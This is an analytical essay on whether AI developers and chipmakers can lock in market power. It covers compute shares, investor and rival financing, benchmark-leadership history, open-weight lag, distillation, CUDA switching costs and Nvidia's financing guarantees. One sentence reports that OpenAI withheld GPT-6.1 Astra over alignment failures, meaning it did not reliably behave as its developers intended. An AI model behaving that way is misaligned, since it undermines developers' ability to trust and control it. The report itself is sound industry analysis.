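Epoch AI calculated what would happen if the two largest independent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, kept increasing their compute faster than everyone else. The scenario starts with the two holding a combined 20 per cent of the world's compute, near the top of Epoch AI's estimate for the end of 2025. It assumes that their compute quadruples every year while the world total triples, so their share grows by a third each year. Their share would pass 47 per cent after three years and reach about 84 per cent after five,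 which Epoch AI rounds to 80. A sixth year at the same rates would take it above 100 per cent.

Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration, and chip supply and capital would probably slow the two developers before they got that far. While their share of compute is small, they can grow by outbidding other users for chips that manufacturers have already made or plan to make. The price of renting AI chips rose by about 30 per cent in 2026, partly because of this bidding. Once the two developers use most of the world's compute, they have few users left to outbid and can grow only as fast as manufacturers expand total production. TSMC and the memory makers have already sold most of their capacity for 2026.

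More money would eventually bring more factories, but spending is already huge. Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. This spending already takes most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the construction. To keep quadrupling compute after the spare capacity is gone, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, even with better chips. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030, close to 8 per cent of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

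OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, but its own forecast for 2027 implies slower growth, of about 2.5-fold a year. Even if the projection of 80 per cent came true, that share would belong to two competing companies, and either could still overtake the other.

### Money from investors and chips from a rival

A follower can pay for its compute with investors' money instead of revenue. The smaller firm in the invented example needs $5 billion a year from investors, who may provide it if they think the firm could one day replace the larger one. Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026). It raised about $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public in November 2026, according to *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (IBTimes UK, 2026).

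Some of this outside money comes from the companies that own the chips. Sharma (2026) explains in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays* that Microsoft, Google and Amazon invest in OpenAI and Anthropic, then count what the developers spend on cloud computing as revenue. These investments keep more developers competing, making it harder for any one to lock in a lead. But the cloud companies get much of the money back, and they strengthen their own position whichever developer wins.

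A follower can also rent chips from a competitor, as Anthropic did in May 2026 when it took over SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 data centre. SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, which compete with Claude, and three months earlier Musk had publicly called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". The price was $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's share prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). SpaceXAI kept enough of its second data centre, Colossus 2, to train its next model, Grok 5.

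By October the two companies had expanded the deal, and Anthropic may now pay up to $120.5 billion in total. It would pay about $3.1 billion a month from the end of 2026, when it expects to have all the capacity. That is about $37 billion a year, more than twice what OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025. Musk evidently preferred renting out the chips to keeping them from a competitor.

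The deal weakens the idea that a company can lock out rivals by owning compute. It is less reassuring about concentration, because Anthropic was probably already using more compute than SpaceXAI before it signed. The chips went to the developer with more customers, as we would expect from the loop.

It is also unclear how long Anthropic can rely on SpaceX's computing capacity. Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice once the initial terms end in January and March 2027. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Musk said SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. Before the deal grew, analysts estimated in PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) that an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic $3 billion to $5 billion. The deal could also end before the capacity Anthropic has ordered elsewhere is ready.

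An unconfirmed summary of a meeting with analysts, circulated online in November, said the rental would end by mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Neither company had announced a cancellation by then.

### What an investment bust would do

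Investors may be wrong about how much AI will earn. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that spending on AI data centres in the United States will average 3.63 per cent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. Railway construction took 2.24 per cent of GDP a year between 1870 and 1890, according to Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption*. Persuasion puts AI companies' new debt in 2026 at $570 billion.

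A bust would interrupt the loop, but it could still leave the industry more concentrated. In a November article for the Brookings Institution, *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Tom Wheeler (2026) warns that a crash like those of the railway age could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. In the invented example, if investors stopped covering the smaller firm's $5 billion loss, it would have to cut development or close. The larger firm could then use its $40 billion surplus to buy the smaller one's chips cheaply and hire its staff.

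Mint's *Meta’s Manus purchase fits a pattern of global AI industry consolidation* (2026) predicts something similar if confidence in AI falls, with large technology companies buying start-ups in a fire sale. They can already do this without a formal takeover. In 2024 Microsoft paid $650 million to license the technology of Inflection AI and hired its chief executive. At the end of 2025 Nvidia agreed to a $20 billion licensing deal with Groq, a chip start-up, and took on some of its executives.

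A crash could end OpenAI's lead and strengthen the companies that own the data centres. OpenAI and Anthropic depend on rapid growth and expect to spend $1.3 trillion between them by the end of 2030, according to Bloomberg Opinion. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta have profitable businesses outside AI. The AI Now Institute's *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose* argues that such wealth allows the largest companies to survive short-term losses and come out ahead.

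Those companies would be hurt too, because they own large stakes in the developers. Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its reported earnings in the first quarter of 2026, and a fall in Anthropic's value would reverse such gains just when Amazon might want to buy other firms. But Amazon's shopping and cloud businesses would still bring in cash.

Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* suggests that open-weight models could support later innovation even if the boom collapses. Anyone who had downloaded one could keep using it after its developer failed. Newcomers could probably also buy second-hand chips cheaply, but these would lose their value much faster than railway track, because each year's new chips do the same work for less money.

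## How quickly rivals catch up

If a firm had already achieved lock-in, it would keep the best model while its rivals fell further behind. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI calculates for each language model, is the most useful public record for checking this. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. By June 2026, 17 models had taken the top place since GPT-4, holding it for a median of about seven weeks.

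However, eight of those 17 were OpenAI models that replaced other OpenAI models, so OpenAI kept its lead in those cases.

### How the index works

The index combines more than 50 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. No model has results on all of them, and new models find the old ones too easy, so a simple average would mean little. Epoch AI assumes instead that each model has one level of capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

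1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

and Epoch AI looks for the values that best fit all the results at once. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 140 should score about 12 per cent, a model at 150 should score 50 per cent and a model at 160 about 88 per cent. Models at 170 and 180 should both score 98 per cent or more, so the benchmark is no longer much use for telling them apart.

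The index's units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5. When the index began, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the METR time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes half the time.

### Nine changes of leader, three firms

The scores that Epoch AI had on 1 September 2026 give this history once each firm's successive models are put together:

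| Leader | Took the lead | Weeks in the lead | Models that set records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | February 2024 | 6 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | 10 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | 12 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 29 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | March 2025 | 2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 31 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | November 2025 | 3 | Gemini 3 Pro |
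| OpenAI | December 2025 | 26 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | June 2026 | Still leading on 1 September | Claude Fable 5 |

OpenAI led for about 80 per cent of the time between February 2024 and June 2026, and each time it lost the lead, it regained it within 12 weeks. That is a much stronger position than one would infer from the seven-week median. It still isn't lock-in, because two other firms kept passing OpenAI. But only these three firms have led at all, so the record is also compatible with a small group that no other firm can join.

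Eight of the nine new leaders won by less than 3 points. The exception, o1-mini, was one of the first reasoning models and won by more than 6. Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by 0.8 points, and the 90 per cent interval around each score is about 6 points wide. When Epoch AI first counted the 17 leaders, GPT-5.5 Pro was still in front. Epoch AI's scores for old models change slightly whenever it adds new results, and it counts any increase in the top score, however small, as a change at the top. Under a stricter test, several of the leads would last somewhat longer.

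The catch-up lag is the time between a capability's first appearance and its first match by a follower. It is less sensitive to which company is first. OpenAI and Google set 12 records between September 2024 and April 2026. On the September scores, a different company matched each record after a median of about three and a half months. The shortest lag was 16 days and the longest, for OpenAI's o3, was seven months. The o3 lag depends on a small score difference, because xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of o3 after less than three months.

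The lead kept changing in the second half of 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took first place in September with a score of 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). By late October it shared first place with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was close behind (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), compared with the roughly 168 expected from Epoch AI's earlier trend line. A jump of this size is unusual, and if nobody matched it for a year, that would be the best evidence yet for a lasting lead.

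On a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 had to pass Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to take the lead, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI and Google had both released newer models by the end of November. In *AI #197*, the commentator thezvi called OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the latest frontier model but thought it had become less useful in many ways. He kept using Claude Opus 5.5 for most of his work.

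### Leading with less compute

Anthropic used about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimates, and took the lead six months later. The other developers' scores don't closely track their compute either. Google DeepMind was second in compute, but by mid-August 2026 its best score was 157.1, about 5 points behind the leaders. SpaceXAI had the least compute of the five and scored 156.2, a point above Meta. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 157.3, slightly more than any model from Google, Meta or SpaceXAI, even though Chinese companies together own only about 5 per cent of the world's AI compute.

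There are two reasons not to overstate Anthropic's result. Anthropic was catching up in compute during 2026, and Epoch AI reports that some forecasters expected it to finish the year with about as much data-centre capacity as OpenAI. It also had far fewer users to serve. According to Epoch AI, about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving users, which would leave about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and development. If serving customers took up 27 per cent of Anthropic's chips, the upper limit for its spending in the first half of 2026, it would also have had about 870,000 left. The calculation is rough because it mixes two periods, but Anthropic may have had no real disadvantage in the compute it could use to build models.

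Anthropic's two leads in 2024 are better evidence that a smaller developer can take the lead, since its cloud bill that year was reportedly just over 40 per cent of OpenAI's. But both leads ended within three months, and Anthropic did not lead again until it had much more compute.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Customers can run an open-weight model without paying its developer, which limits what the leading firm can charge for anything the open model does equally well. From January to late May 2026, the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones on average, according to Epoch AI. The average gap between 2023 and October 2025 was three months.

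Epoch AI calculated the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. It recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results, and treated the open model as having caught up with an earlier leader if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of those runs. This test favours open models. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher central score, the lag grew to six months. The average gap on the index was 8 points.

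The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how far leading open-weight models lag behind the frontier on hacking tasks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems for a technically minded beginner to work that needs a decade of experience. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

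AISI also ran the models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is weaker than Opus 4.5. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. But the simulated attack is closer to what the newest models are for, and a follower that keeps up only on short tasks may lose the most valuable customers.

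The followers' models are cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of the network attack cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The lag may have grown since then. Mantell and Stewart reported in October that the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. AISI had warned in July that open models might not repeat the large jump that the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

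Most leading open-weight models are Chinese. Across open and closed models together, Chinese developers have lagged a little more than these figures suggest. Epoch AI estimates that they have trailed American developers by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

### How followers learn from leaders

A follower starts with everything the leaders have published. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. Secrecy gives limited protection, because a competent rival may get half of what it needs from knowing that something works and roughly what it looks like from outside. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024 without explaining how it had trained them. DeepSeek's R1 passed one of them, o1-mini, on the index 130 days later,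 before any of OpenAI's American rivals did. DeepSeek then published the model and a description of its method.

Staff who move to a rival take unpublished knowledge with them. In April 2025 Meta's best model was nearly 12 points behind the leader. Meta then spent heavily on hiring researchers from its competitors, and a year later its Muse Spark model was 6 points behind. By August 2026 the gap had widened again to about 7 points. Meta was also moving computing power to its AI laboratory, so the new staff may not explain all of the progress. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati founded in 2025, is a clearer example of what experienced staff can do. In July 2026 one of its first models reached the level that GPT-5 had reached 11 months earlier.

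Followers can also use distillation, training their own models on a leader's outputs. In 2023 a Stanford team made a chatbot called Alpaca this way for less than $600, using 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) tested such imitations and found that they had mostly copied ChatGPT's style and were hardly better than before on tasks the examples did not cover.

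Copying works better with reasoning models, whose outputs can include the intermediate steps. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training several small models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. At one model size, DeepSeek also trained a model to reason by trial and error instead. The model trained on the examples did better and needed much less compute. DeepSeek was copying its own model, but the method would work the same way on a competitor's.

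In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's outputs. It claimed in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. Anthropic has an interest in making its rivals look dependent on it, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much the rivals' models improved. If open-weight developers catch up largely by copying, leaders could lengthen the lag by hiding their models' reasoning, checking who their customers are, or delaying release, but these measures would not stop a follower that does its own research.

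### Cheaper training and who benefits from it

Better training methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that this requirement halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3. In January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that the yearly factor had risen to about four.

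The index gives a rough check. OpenAI's small open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, from August 2025, scored about 10 points higher than the original GPT-4 with roughly 1/38 of the training compute, by Epoch AI's estimates. Over the 29 months between them, that is a reduction in compute of at least 4.5-fold a year. This probably overstates the small model's efficiency, because its total leaves out the compute of any larger models that helped produce its training data.

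Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, and a follower has a fifth of the compute that the leader used for its best model. The follower can match that model in about 18 months without adding chips, or in about nine months if its own compute also triples every year. By then, the leader will have applied the same better methods to its larger stock of chips. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish these two effects in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. More efficient training lets more developers reach any fixed level of capability, but it also lets the developer with the most compute go further, so it does not by itself close the gap with the leader's newest model.

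*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) gives a reason to think that the largest firms gain more than everyone else. It starts from an estimate that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers trained small models with and without the main inventions of that period, expecting to account for most of the gain, but these inventions explained less than a factor of 10. Others from the literature added less than another factor of 10, leaving most of the gain unexplained.

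They then compared methods at several scales. Most inventions helped small and larger models about equally, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, kept growing as they added compute. When they extended that trend to the size of frontier models, they could account for a gain of about 6,930-fold, most of it from the switch to transformers. A developer with little compute would have seen only a small part of this gain.

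Suppose a method doubles efficiency for a small developer, and that gain triples with every hundredfold increase in compute. A firm with 10,000 times as much compute would get an 18-fold gain from the same method, which would put university laboratories and small start-ups at a large disadvantage. But the leader's gain would be only about 1.7 times that of a rival with a tenth of its compute, and the rival could make up that difference in six months at the usual rate of progress. The finding therefore supports the idea of a closed group at the top better than that of a single permanent leader.

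The result depends heavily on one invention and on extrapolation from much smaller models than the ones that matter. It also concerns how well models predict text, while many recent gains have come from training models to reason. If those gains also grow with scale, a small developer is held back further because it can't afford the experiments that would show which ideas are worth pursuing.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

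The index covers only models with enough public results, and developers sometimes hold back their best models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that selected partners had been using the model before any public release. OpenAI led the index at the time, and Anthropic did not pass OpenAI until June. But Anthropic may already have had the stronger model in April, at least for cybersecurity.

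OpenAI later withheld models of its own. thezvi's *AI #188* reports that it pulled GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, meaning the model did not reliably behave as its developers intended. In November it limited GPT-6 Cyber to approved security customers. PYMNTS reports that this model found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. That month, Bogaart and colleagues described an open-weight model, GLM 5.3, that had built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. But GLM 5.3 worked from published patches, which reveal where a flaw is, while GPT-6 Cyber had to find the flaws itself, and outsiders could not fairly compare the two.

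A lead can be more valuable when the developer keeps its model private, because rivals cannot copy the model's outputs and the developer can still use it for its own research. But an unreleased model brings in little revenue, and OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra made it easier for Anthropic to take the lead in November.

Public scores have other weaknesses, most of which make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. According to Epoch AI, benchmarks usually stop being informative within one to three years because the best models get nearly everything right, so the index needs a steady supply of harder tests. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public tests. AISI's hacking tests, however, may slightly overstate the gap, since its testers made no special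 effort to get the most out of the open models.

A single score also hides differences between kinds of work. Lee found that Claude Fable 5.1 was still 3 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra in software engineering when Astra took the overall lead in September.

### The same lag and a wider gap

Even if a follower stays four months behind the leader, the gap between their scores can grow. Before reasoning models arrived, the top score on the index rose by about 6 points a year, so a four-month lag meant a gap of 2 points. Since September 2024 the top score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so the same lag means a gap of nearly 5 points.

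In early 2026, the best closed models led the best open-weight models by 8 points. If 5 points still correspond to a doubling of the time horizon, the closed models could complete tasks about three times as long. If the open models can complete one-hour tasks and the closed models three-hour tasks, the difference is two hours of skilled work. If both then improve tenfold, the difference grows to 20 hours.

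Whether the leader can charge more for its better model depends on the customer's work. A customer who needs two-hour tasks done will pay extra only until the follower's cheaper model can do them too. A customer whose work would always benefit from a better model, such as a drug company or an AI developer doing its own research, may pay for the best one every time. Such customers could keep the leader's revenue high even if rivals always caught up within a few months, as long as the leader had earned back its costs by then.

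## How software, contracts and investments tie customers to a supplier

A rival that catches up in four months still has to persuade customers to switch. Their software may be written for one supplier's product, they may have signed a long contract, or the supplier may have invested in their business. Nvidia uses all three ties. It supplied 62.5 per cent of the AI computing power that the major chipmakers shipped between April and June 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*.

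### What CUDA does

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its chips. A developer usually writes a model in a framework such as PyTorch, where multiplying two tables of numbers takes only a line or two of code. The framework passes that step to a CUDA library, which chooses a kernel, a small program that splits the work among thousands of processing units on the chip. CUDA's compiler turns the kernel into instructions for Nvidia's hardware.

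A firm that uses only standard PyTorch functions can often switch from Nvidia to another supplier's chips without changing its model code, because AMD, Google and Amazon supply their own versions of the layers underneath. The Straits Times' *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* therefore overstates the difficulty when it claims that a firm that builds on CUDA ties its entire codebase to Nvidia. A developer that has written its own kernels to save time or memory has to rewrite them. It also has to replace the code that moves data between chips, check that the model still gives the same results, and tune everything again, since a kernel that suits one chip's memory may run slowly on another.

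AMD's chips are usually the easiest to move to. AMD's programming language, HIP, closely resembles CUDA, and a free tool translates much of the code automatically. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have quite different designs and their own compilers, so moving hand-written kernels to them takes more work.

### What it costs to move a program

*The Grand Illusion* (Mince, Dinh, Kgomo and colleagues, 2023) tested functions from the main AI frameworks on different kinds of hardware. It found that a framework could lose more than 40 per cent of its key functions when moved to different hardware, and that some of the functions that still worked became too slow to be useful. Google and Amazon have had three years since to improve their software, so the figure is probably lower now.

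Portable compilers reduce the rewriting needed to switch chips. With Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, a developer writes a kernel once in a language close to Python and can compile it for Nvidia's or AMD's chips. *CUDA-Free Inference for LLMs* (2024), written for the PyTorch project, tested two language models running entirely on Triton kernels. On an Nvidia H100, they generated text at 76 to 78 per cent of the speed they reached with CUDA kernels. The test measured how much speed was lost by using portable code on Nvidia's chip, but not how well a rival's chip would perform.

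A loss of speed can cancel a discount. If a competing chip rents for 20 per cent less than Nvidia's but runs the customer's code at 77 per cent of the speed, each unit of work costs about 4 per cent more (0.80 / 0.77 ≈ 1.04).

AI models can do part of the rewriting. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing fast kernels for 250 tasks, and even the best matched PyTorch's speed in fewer than 20 per cent of cases. Current models program far better than those of early 2025. Easier kernel-writing should make customers less dependent on CUDA, although it also helps Nvidia improve its own libraries, and somebody still has to check the ported model at full scale.

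Porting code to another supplier's chips costs about the same whether it will run on a hundred chips or a million. If porting costs $50 million and the new chips do the same work for 20 per cent less, a customer that spends $1 billion a year on chips recovers the cost in three months, while one that spends $10 million a year needs 25 years. CUDA therefore locks in small customers much more than the very large ones that buy most of the chips.

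The behaviour of large customers fits this. Anthropic lists four kinds of chip it runs on, including Amazon's Trainium. Amazon said in July that its chip operation would have annual revenue of more than $25 billion as a separate business, according to Mint's *Nvidia’s trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in*. Even so, investment strategist Anna Wu, cited by Hindustan Times, says Google's TPUs cannot replace Nvidia's more general chips for every use.

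### Cloud contracts

A contract can tie a customer to a supplier even when the customer could leave without technical difficulty. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. The cloud companies had received equity or rights to a share of revenue, along with certain rights to exclusivity, consultation and control. The developers had agreed to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud.

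Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, and the developer promises to spend $3 billion on that company's cloud over three years. A competing provider could offer the same computing power for a third less and still not win the business, because the developer owes the $3 billion anyway. Cloud credits have the same effect, since the developer can't spend them anywhere else.

The FTC staff warned that such partnerships could raise developers' switching costs, limit other firms' access to compute and engineers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that competitors lack. They did not conclude that the partnerships were illegal. Sharma goes further and argues that the deals bind the most promising developers to the companies they might otherwise displace.

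Internal emails that Sharma cites support his account of Microsoft's motive. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was "highly skeptical" that OpenAI was close to a breakthrough, but the worst outcome he could imagine was that OpenAI would leave Microsoft's cloud for Amazon's and then invent something important there. Microsoft invested, and by mid-2026 it owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI and had the right to use OpenAI's technology until 2032.

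OpenAI now rents computing power from Oracle and CoreWeave as well as Microsoft, because its needs outgrew the Microsoft partnership. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI still gains value if OpenAI does well using other companies' computers, so Microsoft has less reason to insist on exclusivity than a supplier with no stake would.

### Switching between models

Businesses that use AI models can usually change supplier more easily than model developers can change cloud providers. If an application sends text to a model and gets text back, its programmers may need to change only a few lines of code to try another model. In *Demand for LLMs* (2025), the economist Andrey Fradkin studied use on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives customers access to many developers' models through one interface. New models gained users quickly, then levelled off within weeks. Some took users from competing models, while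 others mainly attracted new users. Many applications used several models at once, which economists call multihoming.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that the leading models changed frequently and that no single model dominated every kind of use. This makes it harder for one developer to lock in the whole market. However, Fradkin did not think models were interchangeable. If customers prefer one model for code and another for translation, each developer can charge slightly more for the work its model does best.

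OpenRouter attracts people who want to switch models, so its data probably overstate how readily customers in general switch. A bank that has connected a model to its records, had its lawyers approve it and trained thousands of employees to use it would have much more to redo than a typical OpenRouter user. Switching may also get harder as companies give AI agents longer jobs, because instructions and safety checks that work with one model can fail with another. But some big customers do switch, as Microsoft and Meta did when they cut back on Claude.

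Using several models protects a customer from price rises, but a supplier can also refuse to sell. Cursor's code editor lets programmers choose among models from different developers. SpaceX, which already owned one of OpenAI's competitors, SpaceXAI, bought Cursor. OpenAI then announced on 28 August 2026 that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models, and proposed 12 November as the date.

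Eleven weeks was probably enough time for Cursor to send the work to other models, since it already offered several. The greater danger was that programmers who preferred OpenAI's models would leave Cursor for OpenAI's own coding tools. Any company that builds applications on a frontier model faces the same risk if the model's developer also sells applications. But one developer can't shut such a company out of the market unless the other leading developers also refuse to supply it, and each of them would be giving up sales that a competitor could take.

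### When the supplier pays the customer

Like the cloud companies, Nvidia helps create demand for its own products. It buys shares in AI companies, which then use some of the money to buy its chips or rent them from a cloud provider.

Nvidia (2026) reported in its filing for the quarter to 26 July that it held $99 billion of equity investments and had promised to invest another $25 billion, subject to conditions. Excluding some shares that it can't yet sell, its holdings were $93.9 billion in July. By the same measure, they had grown to $109.7 billion in October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026).

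In the six months to July, Nvidia spent $42.4 billion on equity securities, compared with $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025. If the recipients had spent all of that money on Nvidia chips, it would have paid for about a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre sales. The actual share is unknown. It could be smaller, because some recipients finance buildings and buy no chips, and the others also pay for staff and electricity. But a company with new capital can also borrow more, so it may buy more chips than the investment alone would cover.

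An investment alone does not oblige a company to buy from its investor. Nvidia has invested $30 billion in OpenAI, and in November it still planned to invest $10 billion in Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times. Anthropic continued to use chips from Google and Amazon. To bind a customer, Nvidia needs an additional term in the deal, such as the one it obtained in Ohio.

### The Ohio guarantee

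In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee part of OpenAI's lease and power payments at a data centre campus in Pike County, Ohio. In exchange, the campus will contain only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions, under 20-year leases. The agreement covers 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment, more than twice the capacity OpenAI had in all its data centres at the end of 2025.

*NVIDIA Backs OpenAI's Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* (Lilly, 2026) notes that the campus will be the first that OpenAI leases directly, which should make it less reliant on the big cloud companies. In effect, OpenAI is exchanging some dependence on its cloud providers for more dependence on Nvidia, though it can still put other chips in other buildings.

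Nvidia capped its liability at $105 billion. It had considered as much as $250 billion, according to Patrizio (2026), in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*. Its shares fell 5 per cent after the first reports of the higher figure. SB Energy, which will own the campus, could claim on the guarantee if OpenAI failed to make its payments, whether or not OpenAI was insolvent. Avcioglu (2026), in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*, explains that Nvidia would generally cover the difference between a guaranteed minimum value for the lease and whatever SB Energy recovered from a new tenant or buyer. If the minimum were $10 billion and SB Energy recovered $7 billion, Nvidia would owe $3 billion. OpenAI has agreed to repay Nvidia, but that promise would be worth little if OpenAI were bankrupt.

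None of this can happen soon, because each guarantee takes effect only when its building is ready. Nvidia expects the first to take effect in its fiscal year 2029, which begins on 31 January 2028. Even after a default, Nvidia would have time to check the claim and choose a remedy, according to *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026). By 17 November 2026, Nvidia had paid nothing under any of its guarantees, but it had paid $1.5 billion in advance for shares in SB Energy.

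The guarantee also ends if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. Nvidia has this sort of hold only over customers that can't borrow cheaply on their own. Nvidia said in its filing that it expects the large cloud companies to keep arranging their own land, power and buildings.

### Clouds that Nvidia helps to finance

Nvidia's agreements with smaller AI cloud companies, often called neoclouds, leave more of the risk with Nvidia. The cloud company buys Nvidia's equipment, and Nvidia commits to rent the capacity, typically for six years. If another customer offers more, the cloud company can rent the capacity to that customer instead. Nvidia's commitment shrinks as other customers use the capacity, and in some cases Nvidia gets a share of the revenue.

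Nvidia's losses on these agreements would be largest if demand for AI computing fell, because nobody else would want the capacity. Its chip sales would probably fall at the same time.

Neoclouds are attractive to Nvidia because they are unlikely to design their own chips. Daniel Newman, who runs the research firm Futurum, calls them Nvidia's "biggest sustained bet" for this reason in Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. Nvidia's data-centre sales to customers other than hyperscalers nearly tripled in a year, to $47.5 billion in the quarter to October. Sales to hyperscalers rose 71 per cent to $60.1 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The non-hyperscaler customers also include industrial companies and other businesses, so Nvidia's financing explains only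 part of the growth.

| Arrangement | What it requires of the customer | When Nvidia loses money |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in a customer | Nothing, unless another clause requires purchases | The company's value falls |
| Ohio guarantee, up to $105 billion | Nvidia equipment at that site, with limited exceptions | OpenAI defaults and a new tenant or buyer pays too little |
| Neocloud agreements, $32 billion in October | Buying Nvidia's equipment at the start | Too few other customers rent the capacity |
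| Sales not yet paid for, $81 billion in October | Payment, usually soon after delivery | The customer can't pay |

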